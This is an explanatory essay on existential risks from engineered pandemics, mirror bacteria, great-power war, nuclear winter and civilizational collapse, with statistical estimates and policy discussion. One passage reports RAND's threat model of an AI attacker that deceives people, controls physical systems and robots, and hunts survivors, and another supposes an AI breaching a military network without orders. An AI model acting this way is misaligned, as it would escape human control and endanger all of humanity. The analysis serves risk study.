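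A team at RAND, an American research organisation, focused on that remaining difficulty. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it by working out in detail how an AI system might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate to kill every human being. They did not ask whether an AI system would want to do this or estimate how likely it was.

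A RAND team found no plausible way to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. The team could not tell whether extinction from pathogens was likely and could not rule it out, a conclusion quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). It thought that designers could probably make a pathogen almost completely lethal, and that an AI system could help the disease spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would certainly isolate themselves once they realised what was happening.

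The attacker would therefore have to keep finding and killing survivors after the pandemic had killed most people. According to Scientific American, a few thousand people could be enough to revive the species eventually. This makes accidental extinction very unlikely, at least from a disease that spreads only between people. It is also a serious problem for human attackers, who would need to stay alive and organised while the society that supplied them collapsed. The survivors might still die out later. The Sociable quotes the team's warning that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster.

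### Estimates from the historical record

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate the risk in three ways. The simplest used an informal survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, compared with 0.05% for a natural one. Nobody had checked how well the participants estimated probabilities.

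Another estimate starts with research on pathogens that could cause pandemics. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, had put the annual chance that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. That gives between 0.016% and 0.8% a year worldwide. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or permanent collapse, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary" and very conservative.

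They also extrapolated from past violence. The number of people killed in terrorist attacks and wars roughly follows a power law, in which the frequency of events falls by the same factor each time the death toll rises tenfold. For chemical and biological terrorism, this factor is about three. If the pattern holds all the way up, the chance that a given attack kills more than five billion people is

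(5,000,000,000)^−0.5 ≈ 0.000014

or about one in 70,000. With one attack a year, and a 10% chance that an attack on this scale ends in extinction, the annual risk is about 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 2% by 2100 |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% per century |
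| Power law for terrorism | 0.014% per century |
| Power law for warfare | 0.005% per century |

The highest figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest. The power-law estimate extrapolates very far from the data, even though it looks the most objective. The 2001 anthrax letters were the only deadly bioterrorist attack in the records Millett and Snyder-Beattie use, and they killed five people. A pattern among small attacks may not continue up to five billion deaths, where the attacker would face all the obstacles that the RAND team describes. The historical estimates might also be much too low, because they leave out future technology. If designing a pathogen became cheap and easy enough, the past frequency of attacks would be little help in predicting future ones.

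Millett and Snyder-Beattie used these figures to argue that reducing the risk is good value for money. They supposed that spending $250 billion on the world's health systems over a century would cut extinction risk by 1%, and that extinction would mean the loss of about 10^16 years of life. Even on their lowest estimate, this spending was at least 100 times more cost-effective than reducing small biological attacks. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* discusses the paper in a series on how such calculations become inflated. The 10^16 figure comes from assuming that ten billion people would otherwise be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years, and therefore that nothing else would end humanity in that period.

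### Mirror bacteria

Both analyses mostly concern diseases that pass from person to person. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and colleagues warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, a danger that might not have the same limits. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell with these forms reversed.

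Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and many of the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check recognise their targets the same way. Adamala and her colleagues feared that a mirror bacterium could evade many of these defences and infect people, animals and plants. If it could live in soil and water, it would not need human hosts to survive. Neither the trade-off that restrains natural diseases nor a community's isolation would then give much protection. A laboratory accident might be enough to start such an outbreak.

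According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post that accompanied the warning, most scientists who had considered mirror life had expected it to be harmless because it would interact so little with ordinary life, and some had been working towards creating it. Many of them changed their minds after looking more closely and signed the warning, advising against creating mirror bacteria under any level of containment and asking funders not to pay for such work.

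Other scientists are less convinced. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that a Dr Perrin thought the warning said too little about the immune system's capacity to respond and about the many drugs that might help. Perrin also noted that virulence is complicated, and that a microbe that escapes some defences does not necessarily cause disease. The evidence will have to come from theory and from experiments on separate mirror molecules, because nobody can settle the question by making a mirror bacterium and watching what it does.

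In a brief published by the United Nations University, a scientific advisory board rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. The difficulty is deciding how close researchers should come to creating mirror life. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists would already forbid mirror ribosomes, the machinery a mirror cell would use to make its proteins.

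There is probably still time to decide. BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and that experts expect the technical problems to take another 10 to 30 years to solve. But at the end of 2025, a group of experts warned that other research could inadvertently make this much easier. The forum post's estimate of "decades" also did not account for the possibility that AI would speed up biology.

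The response to the threat of mirror life has been quick by the standards of science policy, but most of it is voluntary. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants at a 2025 conference at Asilomar in California signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly rules out severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund attempts to make mirror organisms. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* proposes extending such restrictions to other funders and establishing an international norm against creating mirror life.

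The main British research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted by The Biologist, is disappointed that there was no immediate moratorium. If public funders and large foundations refused to pay for mirror biology research, it would be harder to do, but a government or a rich individual could still fund it.

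### What AI changes

AI systems could enable more people to make biological weapons, and could help those who already can to make more dangerous ones. Most public debate and the best experiment are about the first risk.

A randomized trial published in February 2026 tested whether language models help novices in a real laboratory. Some of the 153 participants could use models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, which would be four people and five people if the groups were about the same size.

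The result is mildly reassuring about those models and those users. Laboratory work was hard for almost everyone, whatever help they had. But so few people finished that, with groups of this size, even a true doubling of the success rate would have been statistically significant only about three times in ten. The models are also more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. The participants were beginners, so the trial cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist or a state programme.

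Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers' safety assessments overstate the barrier posed by tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by doing. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses while building a bomb. The trial of 153 volunteers suggests that a lack of practical skill does stop most beginners. This doesn't completely answer Brent and McKelvey's argument, because the person to worry about is rare and determined, and an average result is weak evidence about what such a person could do.

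For extinction risk, the distinction between known and novel weapons matters more, and Anthropic assesses its models separately for each. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Help with a known pathogen could contribute to a terrible pandemic, but no known pathogen seems able to kill everyone. A model that could help create something far worse than any existing disease would raise the risk of extinction much more. Anthropic was judging its own product, although it had little commercial reason to admit that the model could help well-resourced attackers.

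AI might also help the defence by speeding up work on diagnostics, vaccines and treatments. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think that improving these could reduce the chance of extinction by many orders of magnitude. They also warn that attack could become easier than defence if the cost and expertise needed to make weapons fall far enough. Whether defences improve before weapons become that easy to make matters more than the total amount of progress.

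An AI system could also be the attacker. The RAND team thought it would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human help. The last is especially hard now, because a pandemic would kill the workers who maintain power stations and data centres. An AI system with a large enough robotic workforce would not have this problem, and could keep hunting for survivors after any human attacker would have died or given up. The most plausible route to extinction by disease may therefore require something close to an AI takeover first.

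### Whether another civilization would take humanity's place

In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill argues that the usual case for preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone makes a mistake. It assumes that after such a pandemic there would be no civilization in our part of the universe, so that cutting the risk by one percentage point makes it one point more likely that a civilization will exist there.

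If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually develop high intelligence, cumulative culture and technology. It would have hundreds of millions of years to do so before the Earth became uninhabitable. If no species did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos.

If both figures are 50%, the chance that neither replacement appears is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If the future of human civilization is worth 100 units and a replacement would be just as good, the future after extinction is worth 75 units in expectation. Preventing extinction therefore gains 25 units instead of 100, which is the 75% reduction that MacAskill mentions.

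The reduction is large, but by itself it would not overturn most conclusions about priorities. Dividing Millett and Snyder-Beattie's most conservative result by four would still leave extinction prevention 25 times as cost-effective as reducing small attacks. Biorisk experts and superforecasters gave probabilities of such an extinction that differed by a factor of a hundred, which matters much more than a factor of four.

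The assumption that the replacements would be equally good has a greater effect. If q is the chance of a replacement and r is its value as a fraction of human civilization's, preventing extinction is worth

100 × (1 − q × r)

With q at 75%, preventing extinction is worth 62.5 units if the replacement would be half as good as humanity, and the full 100 if it would be worthless. If the replacement would do more harm than good, prevention is worth more than 100. If it would be over a third better than human civilization, the value is negative, meaning that on this calculation extinction would improve the long-run future. Anyone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the distant future therefore has to believe not only that humanity's future will be good, but also that the replacement would not be much better.

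MacAskill applies a principle of indifference, treating the civilizations as equally valuable, for people who think they cannot predict which kind would do better. He suspects that most readers expect aliens and other species to do worse than humans. One reason to agree with them is that human descendants are more likely to care about things that humans now value. This reason is weak if present human values are badly mistaken, and human futures could also vary enormously. Nobody has evidence about whether a new species would be crueller or kinder than ours.

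The probabilities are almost as uncertain. As far as anyone knows, a technological civilization has appeared on Earth only once. That is little evidence of how likely another would be, because people could only find themselves on a planet where one had appeared. The estimate for aliens also rests on theory. MacAskill cites work by Robin Hanson and colleagues, who infer from humanity's early appearance in the history of the universe that expanding civilizations may be common enough to fill space later on. He also cites S. Jay Olson, whose predictions depend on the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that gives more weight to theories on which more observers exist. If both of MacAskill's figures were 10%, the chance of a replacement would be 19%, and preventing extinction would still be worth 81 units out of 100.

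The value of preventing extinction also depends on its cause. A disease that infected only humans would leave apes, elephants and other intelligent animals alive. Mirror bacteria might kill many of them too, and MacAskill notes that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability. If a disaster left only the aliens as a possible replacement, preventing it would be worth 50 units, twice as much as preventing the human disease. *Not all x-risk is the same* applies similar reasoning to other dangers and estimates that preventing AI from spreading without limit is three times as important as preventing other existential catastrophes of the same probability. That ranking depends heavily on how good a civilization the AI systems would create.

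MacAskill mainly argues against the belief that extinction is the only event whose long-run effects anyone can predict. People who hold this belief could reject the discount by insisting that humans would do better than whoever replaced them. But they would then be predicting which of two civilizations would have the better future, which they believe nobody can do. If we can make that judgement about humans and aliens, it is hard to see why we couldn't make it about the rival governments that might win a great-power war.

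## Great-power war and the order that follows it

A great-power war is a war between two or more of the world's strongest states, which today would usually involve the United States, China or Russia. It could do lasting harm through direct destruction, through the political settlement the winner imposes, or by making other catastrophes more likely. The first two are less likely to occur together, because a nuclear war bad enough to threaten civilization would probably leave nobody strong enough to dictate terms to the world. A short conventional war could kill far fewer people and still decide who governs.

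### Whether major war has declined

Over the last few centuries, great powers fought each other about twice a century. They have not fought since 1945, or since 1953 if China already counted as a great power when it fought the United States in Korea. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker treats this "Long Peace" as part of a broad decline in violence. His critics think it could easily be luck, because wars vary so much in size.

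*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Aaron Clauset, 2018) studied 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, their sizes fit a power law in which the chance that a war kills at least x soldiers is proportional to x^−0.53. Wars that reach ten times a given death toll are therefore about 30% as common as wars that reach that toll. A few enormous wars cause most of the deaths. The Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, killed as many soldiers as about 625 wars with 26,625 deaths each, and each of those smaller wars would rank among the deadliest quarter. Even if the risk of an enormous war never changed, most decades would pass without one.

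To test whether the risk had changed, Clauset kept the dates of the 95 wars, gave each one a size drawn at random from the historical record, and repeated this many times. In the actual record, 10 large wars (those in the deadliest quarter) began between 1914 and 1939, but only 5 between 1940 and 2003. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003, even though the risk in them was constant. If the real risk is also constant, the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century. His follow-up, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), estimates that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years to become statistically significant evidence of a change.

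Because the test would take another century to detect a change, it cannot rule out that one has already happened. Clauset claims only that any change was not dramatic. The test also combines wars from all over the world, and Clauset suggests that peace among the European powers may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. In that case, the risk of great-power war could have fallen while the overall risk of war stayed the same.

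In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also rejects the claim that war has declined. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he finds that the typical rate at which countries started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. He finds no such fall in how deadly wars become. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculates that a war that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has about a 1% chance of becoming more intense than any international war of the past two centuries. If there are 50 such wars in a century, the chance that at least one becomes that intense is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The chance that one kills more than 1% of the world's population in battle is about 13%.

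Braumoeller argues that small wars become huge ones because leaders hate to lose. Each leader keeps taking one more step that seems reasonable and perhaps reversible, until the war is far larger than anyone intended. If Braumoeller is right, the world wars had no special cause that later generations could simply avoid.

Pinker told National Geographic that Braumoeller lumps trivial uses of force together with major wars. When the United States fired cruise missiles into Sudan in 1998, for example, it ran much less risk of escalation than when it invaded Iraq in 2003. This is a good objection to Braumoeller's figures on how often conflicts start, but it weakens Clauset's test only slightly, because that test counts only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Pinker also accepts that the sizes of wars have a heavy tail, and wrote that a war killing 100 million people was extremely unlikely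 but "not astronomically unlikely".

A more serious objection is that gaps in the data make the nineteenth century look too peaceful, which would hide a later decline in war. Clauset and Braumoeller both use the Correlates of War database, which includes wars from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries only if Britain or France recognised the opponents as states. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm* that it therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. Its first war is in 1823, so it also leaves out the Napoleonic Wars.

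Spagat and his co-authors use a newer database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, which includes wars against opponents that were not recognised states. They find that wars began much less often after 1950, with strong evidence of a decline even when they consider only the larger ones. They attribute the change partly to the Korean War. North Korea tried to conquer the South, American-led forces then tried to conquer the North, and both attempts ended in disaster. Afterwards, the United States, the Soviet Union and China competed fiercely at the edges of their spheres of influence but mostly left one another's core territory alone.

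The new data make a general decline in conventional war more believable, but they are less informative about great powers. The wars missing from the older database are overwhelmingly from the nineteenth century, and many were colonial conquests. Strong states could stop conquering weak ones without becoming any less likely to fight each other.

Stephen Clare, in *How likely is World War III?* (2022), looks at major wars directly and finds that a constant risk would give only a 21% chance of a peace as long as the one since 1945. At two great-power wars a century, or a risk of 2% a year, the chance of none in the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 is 0.98^77, or about 0.21. Extending the period to 2026 lowers the chance to about 0.19. Someone who initially thought this rate and one a quarter as high were equally likely should now, given the peace since 1945, favour the lower rate by a little over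 three to one.

A long peace is therefore only weak evidence of lower risk. Clare adds that nuclear weapons have given great powers more to lose from fighting each other, and trade has made peace more profitable. Both are good reasons to favour the lower rate. But even at 0.5% a year, the chance of a great-power war by 2100 would be about 31%, and nuclear weapons would make such a war far more destructive.

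### How large a war could become

Clare puts the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at around 10% this century, and the chance of one that causes extinction at just under 1%. Clare and Martin (2022) explain in *How bad could a war get?* that the second figure is a rough calculation that starts by assuming a new war will continue to break out about every two years.

Clauset's power law gives a similar answer. About half of the wars in his data killed more than 7,061 soldiers. Among those, the expected share that would kill at least eight billion is

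(8,000,000,000 / 7,061)^−0.53 ≈ 0.0006

With 50 wars a century, that is about a 1.7% chance per century. The calculation extends the curve to a war nearly 500 times as deadly as the largest in the data, and it counts everyone on Earth, including children, as a battle death. It has the same weakness as the power-law estimates for bioterrorism.

Clare and Martin find no strong technological reason to think that the pattern continues all the way to extinction. A comment beneath the post clarifies that this judgement excludes the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI. A war would have to involve technologies of this kind to threaten people in countries far from the fighting. Of these threats, researchers have studied the effects of nuclear weapons on the climate most closely.

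### Nuclear winter

A nuclear explosion over a city gives off enough heat to ignite materials kilometres away, and its blast wrecks buildings and starts more fires. If there is plenty to burn and the weather is right, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards.

How long the soot stays in the air depends heavily on how high it rises. Rain and contact with the ground clear it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere has almost no rain, and sunlight heats the dark particles there and lifts them higher, so they can remain for years while winds spread them around the world. The soot blocks sunlight, so the land cools quickly and rainfall changes. Crops then fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

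In 2022, climate, crop and fishery scientists estimated how nuclear war would affect food supplies. They modelled six wars, each lasting a week, that put different amounts of soot into the stratosphere. A teragram (Tg) is a million tonnes, and 100 kilotons is roughly six or seven times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

| Soot | Weapons | Power of each | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
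|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five wars are between India and Pakistan. The last involves attacks on the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and Britain. In that war, average temperatures over cropland fall by as much as 14.8°C, and the world's main crops provide about 90% fewer calories three to four years later. The last column gives the number of people who would starve if everyone else received just enough food to survive.

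These figures assume that countries stop trading food, use up their reserves in the first year and eat half the grain they would otherwise feed to animals. They leave out hardier crops, greenhouses and unusual foods such as seaweed and microbial protein, all of which could save many lives. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage from ultraviolet light, which could cause many more deaths. The distribution of food could matter as much as the climate. If countries shared food equally, wasted none and ate all the crops meant for livestock, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot. Such cooperation seems unlikely just after a nuclear war.

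The strongest criticism is that the fires from a regional nuclear war would put too little soot into the stratosphere to cool the world much. A team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, reached this conclusion in 2018 after simulating such fires. Scientists who had predicted severe cooling replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel for a firestorm. Large forest fires in Canada and Australia have since shown that sunlight can lift smoke high into the stratosphere, as the models predict. But those fires put only 0.006 to 0.02 Tg of soot there, at least 250 times less than the smallest war in the table. They support the mechanism but provide little evidence of how much soot a burning city would produce.

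*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested from the US National Academies, traces the chain of causes from the first explosion to the effects on society. It concludes that uncertainty accumulates at every step. The report contains no new modelling and no estimate of deaths. Scientists know little about how much flammable material modern cities contain, how rubble burns, how high the smoke would rise or how much of it rain would remove. Old urban fires may be poor guides, because building materials and fire safety have changed.

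The committee proposed four wars for future studies to model, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It thought that countries would probably use about half their arsenals, whereas some earlier studies had assumed they would use everything. The largest war in the table involves 4,400 weapons, more than twice as many as the committee's largest, so the figure of five billion deaths looks more like an extreme case than a central estimate. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee wanted researchers to focus less on extremes and more on the range of possible outcomes. But the committee did not find that nuclear winter was unlikely, and its report excluded radioactive fallout.

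Even the worst war in the table would leave survivors. Of the 6.7 billion people in the models (the 2010 population), about 1.4 billion would still have food after two years, before subtracting those killed directly. Australia could probably still feed its people, because its wheat harvest would fall only slightly or might even grow, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. Extinction would require the cold to last much longer, or something else to kill people in the places where farming still worked. This fits the RAND team's conclusion about nuclear weapons.

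In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was about 15 times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, and the superforecasters thought it was 54 times as likely. Most of the direct long-run danger of nuclear war therefore depends on whether the survivors could rebuild.

### How far a victory can fix the future

The settlement of 1945 was about as thorough as any in modern history. The Allies occupied Germany and Japan, and American officials drafted most of Japan's new constitution. Five of the victors took permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council. Each has a veto there and can block any amendment that would remove its seat. Those seats and vetoes have existed for eighty years.

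The settlement was much less successful at preserving governments and their aims. Most of the communist governments that the Soviet Union had installed in Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up two years later. The rules have outlasted two of the governments that first benefited from them, since the communist government in Beijing took over China's seat on the Security Council in 1971 and Russia took the Soviet seat in 1991.

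The United States also emerged from the war as the only country with nuclear weapons. Its monopoly lasted four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949. According to a historical study cited by Spagat and colleagues, many in American policy circles regarded nuclear war as winnable, and even desirable, while their country was dominant. The government never started such a war, and the monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin.

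The United States had few atomic bombs at first, and it could not govern territory with bombs alone. To stop the Soviet Union from building atomic bombs, it would probably have had to defeat and occupy a huge country just after the deadliest war in history. Americans did not want a permanent empire enough to do that.

Braumoeller describes arrangements such as the postwar West and the Concert of Europe, which followed the Napoleonic Wars, as international orders, or sets of shared expectations that let countries act together. According to the Mershon Center, he found that these orders mostly keep the peace among their members but make war with rival orders more likely, and that none of them lasts. If this pattern continued, the victor of a great-power war would have influence for a few decades and might also make a new enemy.

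Advanced AI could make a victor's dominance last longer than it has after past wars. A winner with much better AI might be able to find and sabotage a rival's attempts to catch up, so its lead might grow. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, by contrast, lasted four years. The winner would also need far fewer willing soldiers and officials to govern a conquered country, and with AGI it might be able to lock in its rule.

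If AGI arrived ten years after a war, even a postwar settlement that would otherwise have collapsed after twenty years could determine who controlled AGI. A great-power war in the next few decades might therefore have a much more lasting effect than past wars, even if it killed fewer people.

The winner might not be able to exploit its position. Spies can copy software more easily than a uranium plant, so a monopoly on advanced AI might be even shorter than the nuclear one. A defeated country that still had some nuclear missiles could refuse to surrender. The war might also destroy the chip factories and data centres that the winner needed. The settlement is most worrying if one side wins quickly and keeps its AI industry intact.

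Anyone who argues that preventing such a war would improve the distant future also needs some idea of which postwar settlements would be worse. In 1942, an Axis victory was clearly the worse outcome. The answer might be less clear in a future war, and the war could change the winner's character. Governments at war tend to censor, centralise power and keep secrets, so a winning democracy could end up with few of the institutions it had fought to protect. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, Beckstead worries that a global catastrophe could weaken open societies relative to authoritarian ones, or push the world towards control by a single authoritarian government.

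### War as a risk factor

In *The Precipice*, Ord calls anything that makes existential catastrophe more likely a risk factor. To measure one, he compares the total existential risk at present with what it would be if the factor were as low as possible:

contribution = P(catastrophe, given the factor as it is) − P(catastrophe, given the factor at its minimum)

He guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight each other. His total for that risk is one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points, although he puts the risk from nuclear war itself at only 0.1%. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* considers several ways a war could lead to disaster and estimates the risk at 1–2% by 2100. Both estimates are rough personal judgements and may not be independent.

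Most of this risk comes from what countries do because they are fighting or expect to fight. The Soviet Union built its huge biological weapons programme during the Cold War, although the superpowers never fought each other directly. Beckstead fears that a similar programme would be much more dangerous if the trend towards peace broke down while technology continued to improve.

Fear of losing could also make governments and companies hurry. Effective Thesis' *Preventing Great Power Conflict* warns that countries racing to build more powerful AI might pay less attention to safety and so be more likely to create a system whose goals conflict with human values. Each country might prefer to go slowly if it could trust the others to do the same. The same distrust would make it harder to share information about a new disease or to agree on limits for dangerous research. A war would also leave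 the survivors less able to cope with the next pandemic.

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* argues that work on preventing war could make several dangerous technologies safer at once by improving relations between the great powers. It also says that reducing the chance of war is very difficult. Many governments already try, and it is hard to tell whether any particular effort has made a difference.

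War and crises could also reduce some risks. The two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to a direct line between Washington and Moscow the following year. A war that destroyed chip factories might give people more time to make AI safe. Beckstead considers whether a catastrophe might serve as a warning, but doubts that it would help much with other dangers. The 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, is still a reason to prepare for pandemics, but it did little to make anyone prepare for nuclear war. He also thinks hundreds of millions of deaths would be an enormous loss to suffer for a warning.

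An invented example shows how much of the risk could come from rivalry alone. Suppose that this century could go in one of three ways:

| Relations between great powers | Probability | Existential risk in that case | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 50% | 4% | 2.0 points |
| Hostile rivalry without war | 35% | 8% | 2.8 points |
| War | 15% | 20% | 3.0 points |

The total risk is 7.8%. It would fall to 6% if the great powers were certain to avoid war but remained hostile whenever they would otherwise have fought, and to 4% if they were certain to cooperate. War therefore adds 1.8 points and the remaining hostility adds 2. If direct destruction accounted for only one of the 20 percentage points in the bottom row, it would contribute 0.15 points to the total.

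The example also shows how a successful deterrent could fail to make humanity safer. Suppose that an arms build-up cut the probability of war from 15% to 10%, but reduced the probability of cooperation from 50% to 35% and raised that of hostile rivalry to 55%. The total would still be 7.8% (1.4 + 4.4 + 2.0). The build-up would prevent a third of the wars, but the added rivalry would cancel out the benefit. Real governments don't know these numbers, but they face the same trade-off whenever they try to prevent war by building more weapons.

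### Arms control and AI diplomacy in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed inspections, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Under the treaty's counting rules, the two countries together could deploy 3,100 warheads, fewer than the 4,400 in the largest nuclear-winter scenario. Both have more in storage, so the end of the treaty makes it easier to prepare for a war on that scale. China, whose arsenal is growing, was never a party to the treaty.

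The United States and China have started to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange is due by November.

The channel could be useful in a crisis. If an AI system broke into a foreign military network without orders, the victim might mistake the intrusion for the start of a war, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The dialogue will probably do less to slow the race to build more powerful AI, because neither government can tell from a conversation whether the other has slowed down.

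## Whether civilization would recover

Most pandemics and wars would leave survivors. Even after the largest war in the nuclear-winter studies, around a billion people might still have food. Such a disaster would matter to the distant future mainly if the survivors never rebuilt, or if they rebuilt with different rulers and values. Industrial civilization has never collapsed worldwide, so there is no record of how often it recovers.

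### Two levels of catastrophe

*The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) distinguishes "level 1 events", which kill hundreds of millions of people, from "level 2 events", which end in human extinction. Some people who care most about the distant future think prevention should focus almost entirely on level 2 events, because they believe humanity would eventually recover from anything less. Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that enough people could survive most disasters in well-stocked bunkers, but that a superintelligent machine could seek out the survivors.

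Beckstead disagrees because level 1 events are much more likely. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a level 1 event this century and a 2% chance that civilization would never recover from it. The chance of losing humanity's long-run potential this way is then

0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002

or 0.2%, the same as if there were a 0.2% chance of extinction. If the chance of non-recovery were 10%, level 1 events would be five times as great a threat as that. If it were 0.1%, they would be a twentieth as great.

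Beckstead gives no figure for non-recovery. He thinks a full recovery is significantly more likely than not. But he also thinks the chance of failure is high enough to make the two levels roughly comparable for almost every risk he knows of, with the possible exception of advanced AI.

Subtracting the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's median extinction forecasts from its median catastrophe forecasts gives the probability of a catastrophe with survivors. The last column shows how high the chance of non-recovery would have to be for these catastrophes to be as great a threat as extinction.

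| Forecasters and risk | Catastrophe with survivors | Extinction | Break-even chance of non-recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, engineered pathogens | 0.79% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 3.9% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Experts, nuclear war | 7.5% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Superforecasters, AI | 1.7% | 0.38% | 22% |
| Experts, AI | 9% | 3% | 33% |

If civilization had a 5% chance of failing to recover, survivable nuclear wars would be a greater threat than extinction from nuclear war by the superforecasters' estimates, but a smaller one by the experts'. For AI, extinction would be the greater threat by both groups' estimates. Beckstead's conclusion therefore holds up for pathogens and nuclear war if the chance of non-recovery is at least a few percent.

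### How the damage could become permanent

Part of the case is that scholars do not agree on why incomes, science and (in Beckstead's view) moral attitudes have improved as never before over the last few centuries. The historian David Christian told him that something like industrialization was almost inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge from one generation to the next. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought it depended on an unusual European culture that valued experiment, questioned authority and looked for practical uses for discoveries. Without that culture, he argued, nobody would have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors.

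If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed scientific culture might end progress for good. But the survivors would have one advantage over medieval people, because they would know that science works.

Beckstead also describes ways a level 1 event could do permanent harm. Good research depends on skills that scientists learn from other scientists, and most innovative work happens in a fairly small number of places. A disaster that hit those places hardest could stall science for decades, or end the institutions that support it.

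A long stall would be dangerous even if progress eventually resumed, because it would give other disasters more time to happen. People can also use and spread weapons they could no longer invent. A weakened world might therefore face the next generation of biological weapons without the scientists needed to defend against them.

During the stall, an authoritarian government might take power and later use advanced technology to make its rule permanent. Or a culture hostile to openness and equality might come to dominate the world without any single government imposing it. In either case, humanity could waste most of its potential even if it eventually reached other stars.

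The survivors' descendants would also have to develop dangerous technologies again. Beckstead would rather have capable scientists in open societies build advanced AI than less thoughtful ones working for an authoritarian regime in a violent world. He considered conditions in 2015 favourable by historical standards. Someone who thinks that today's companies and governments are already racing recklessly has less reason to fear that a second attempt would go worse.

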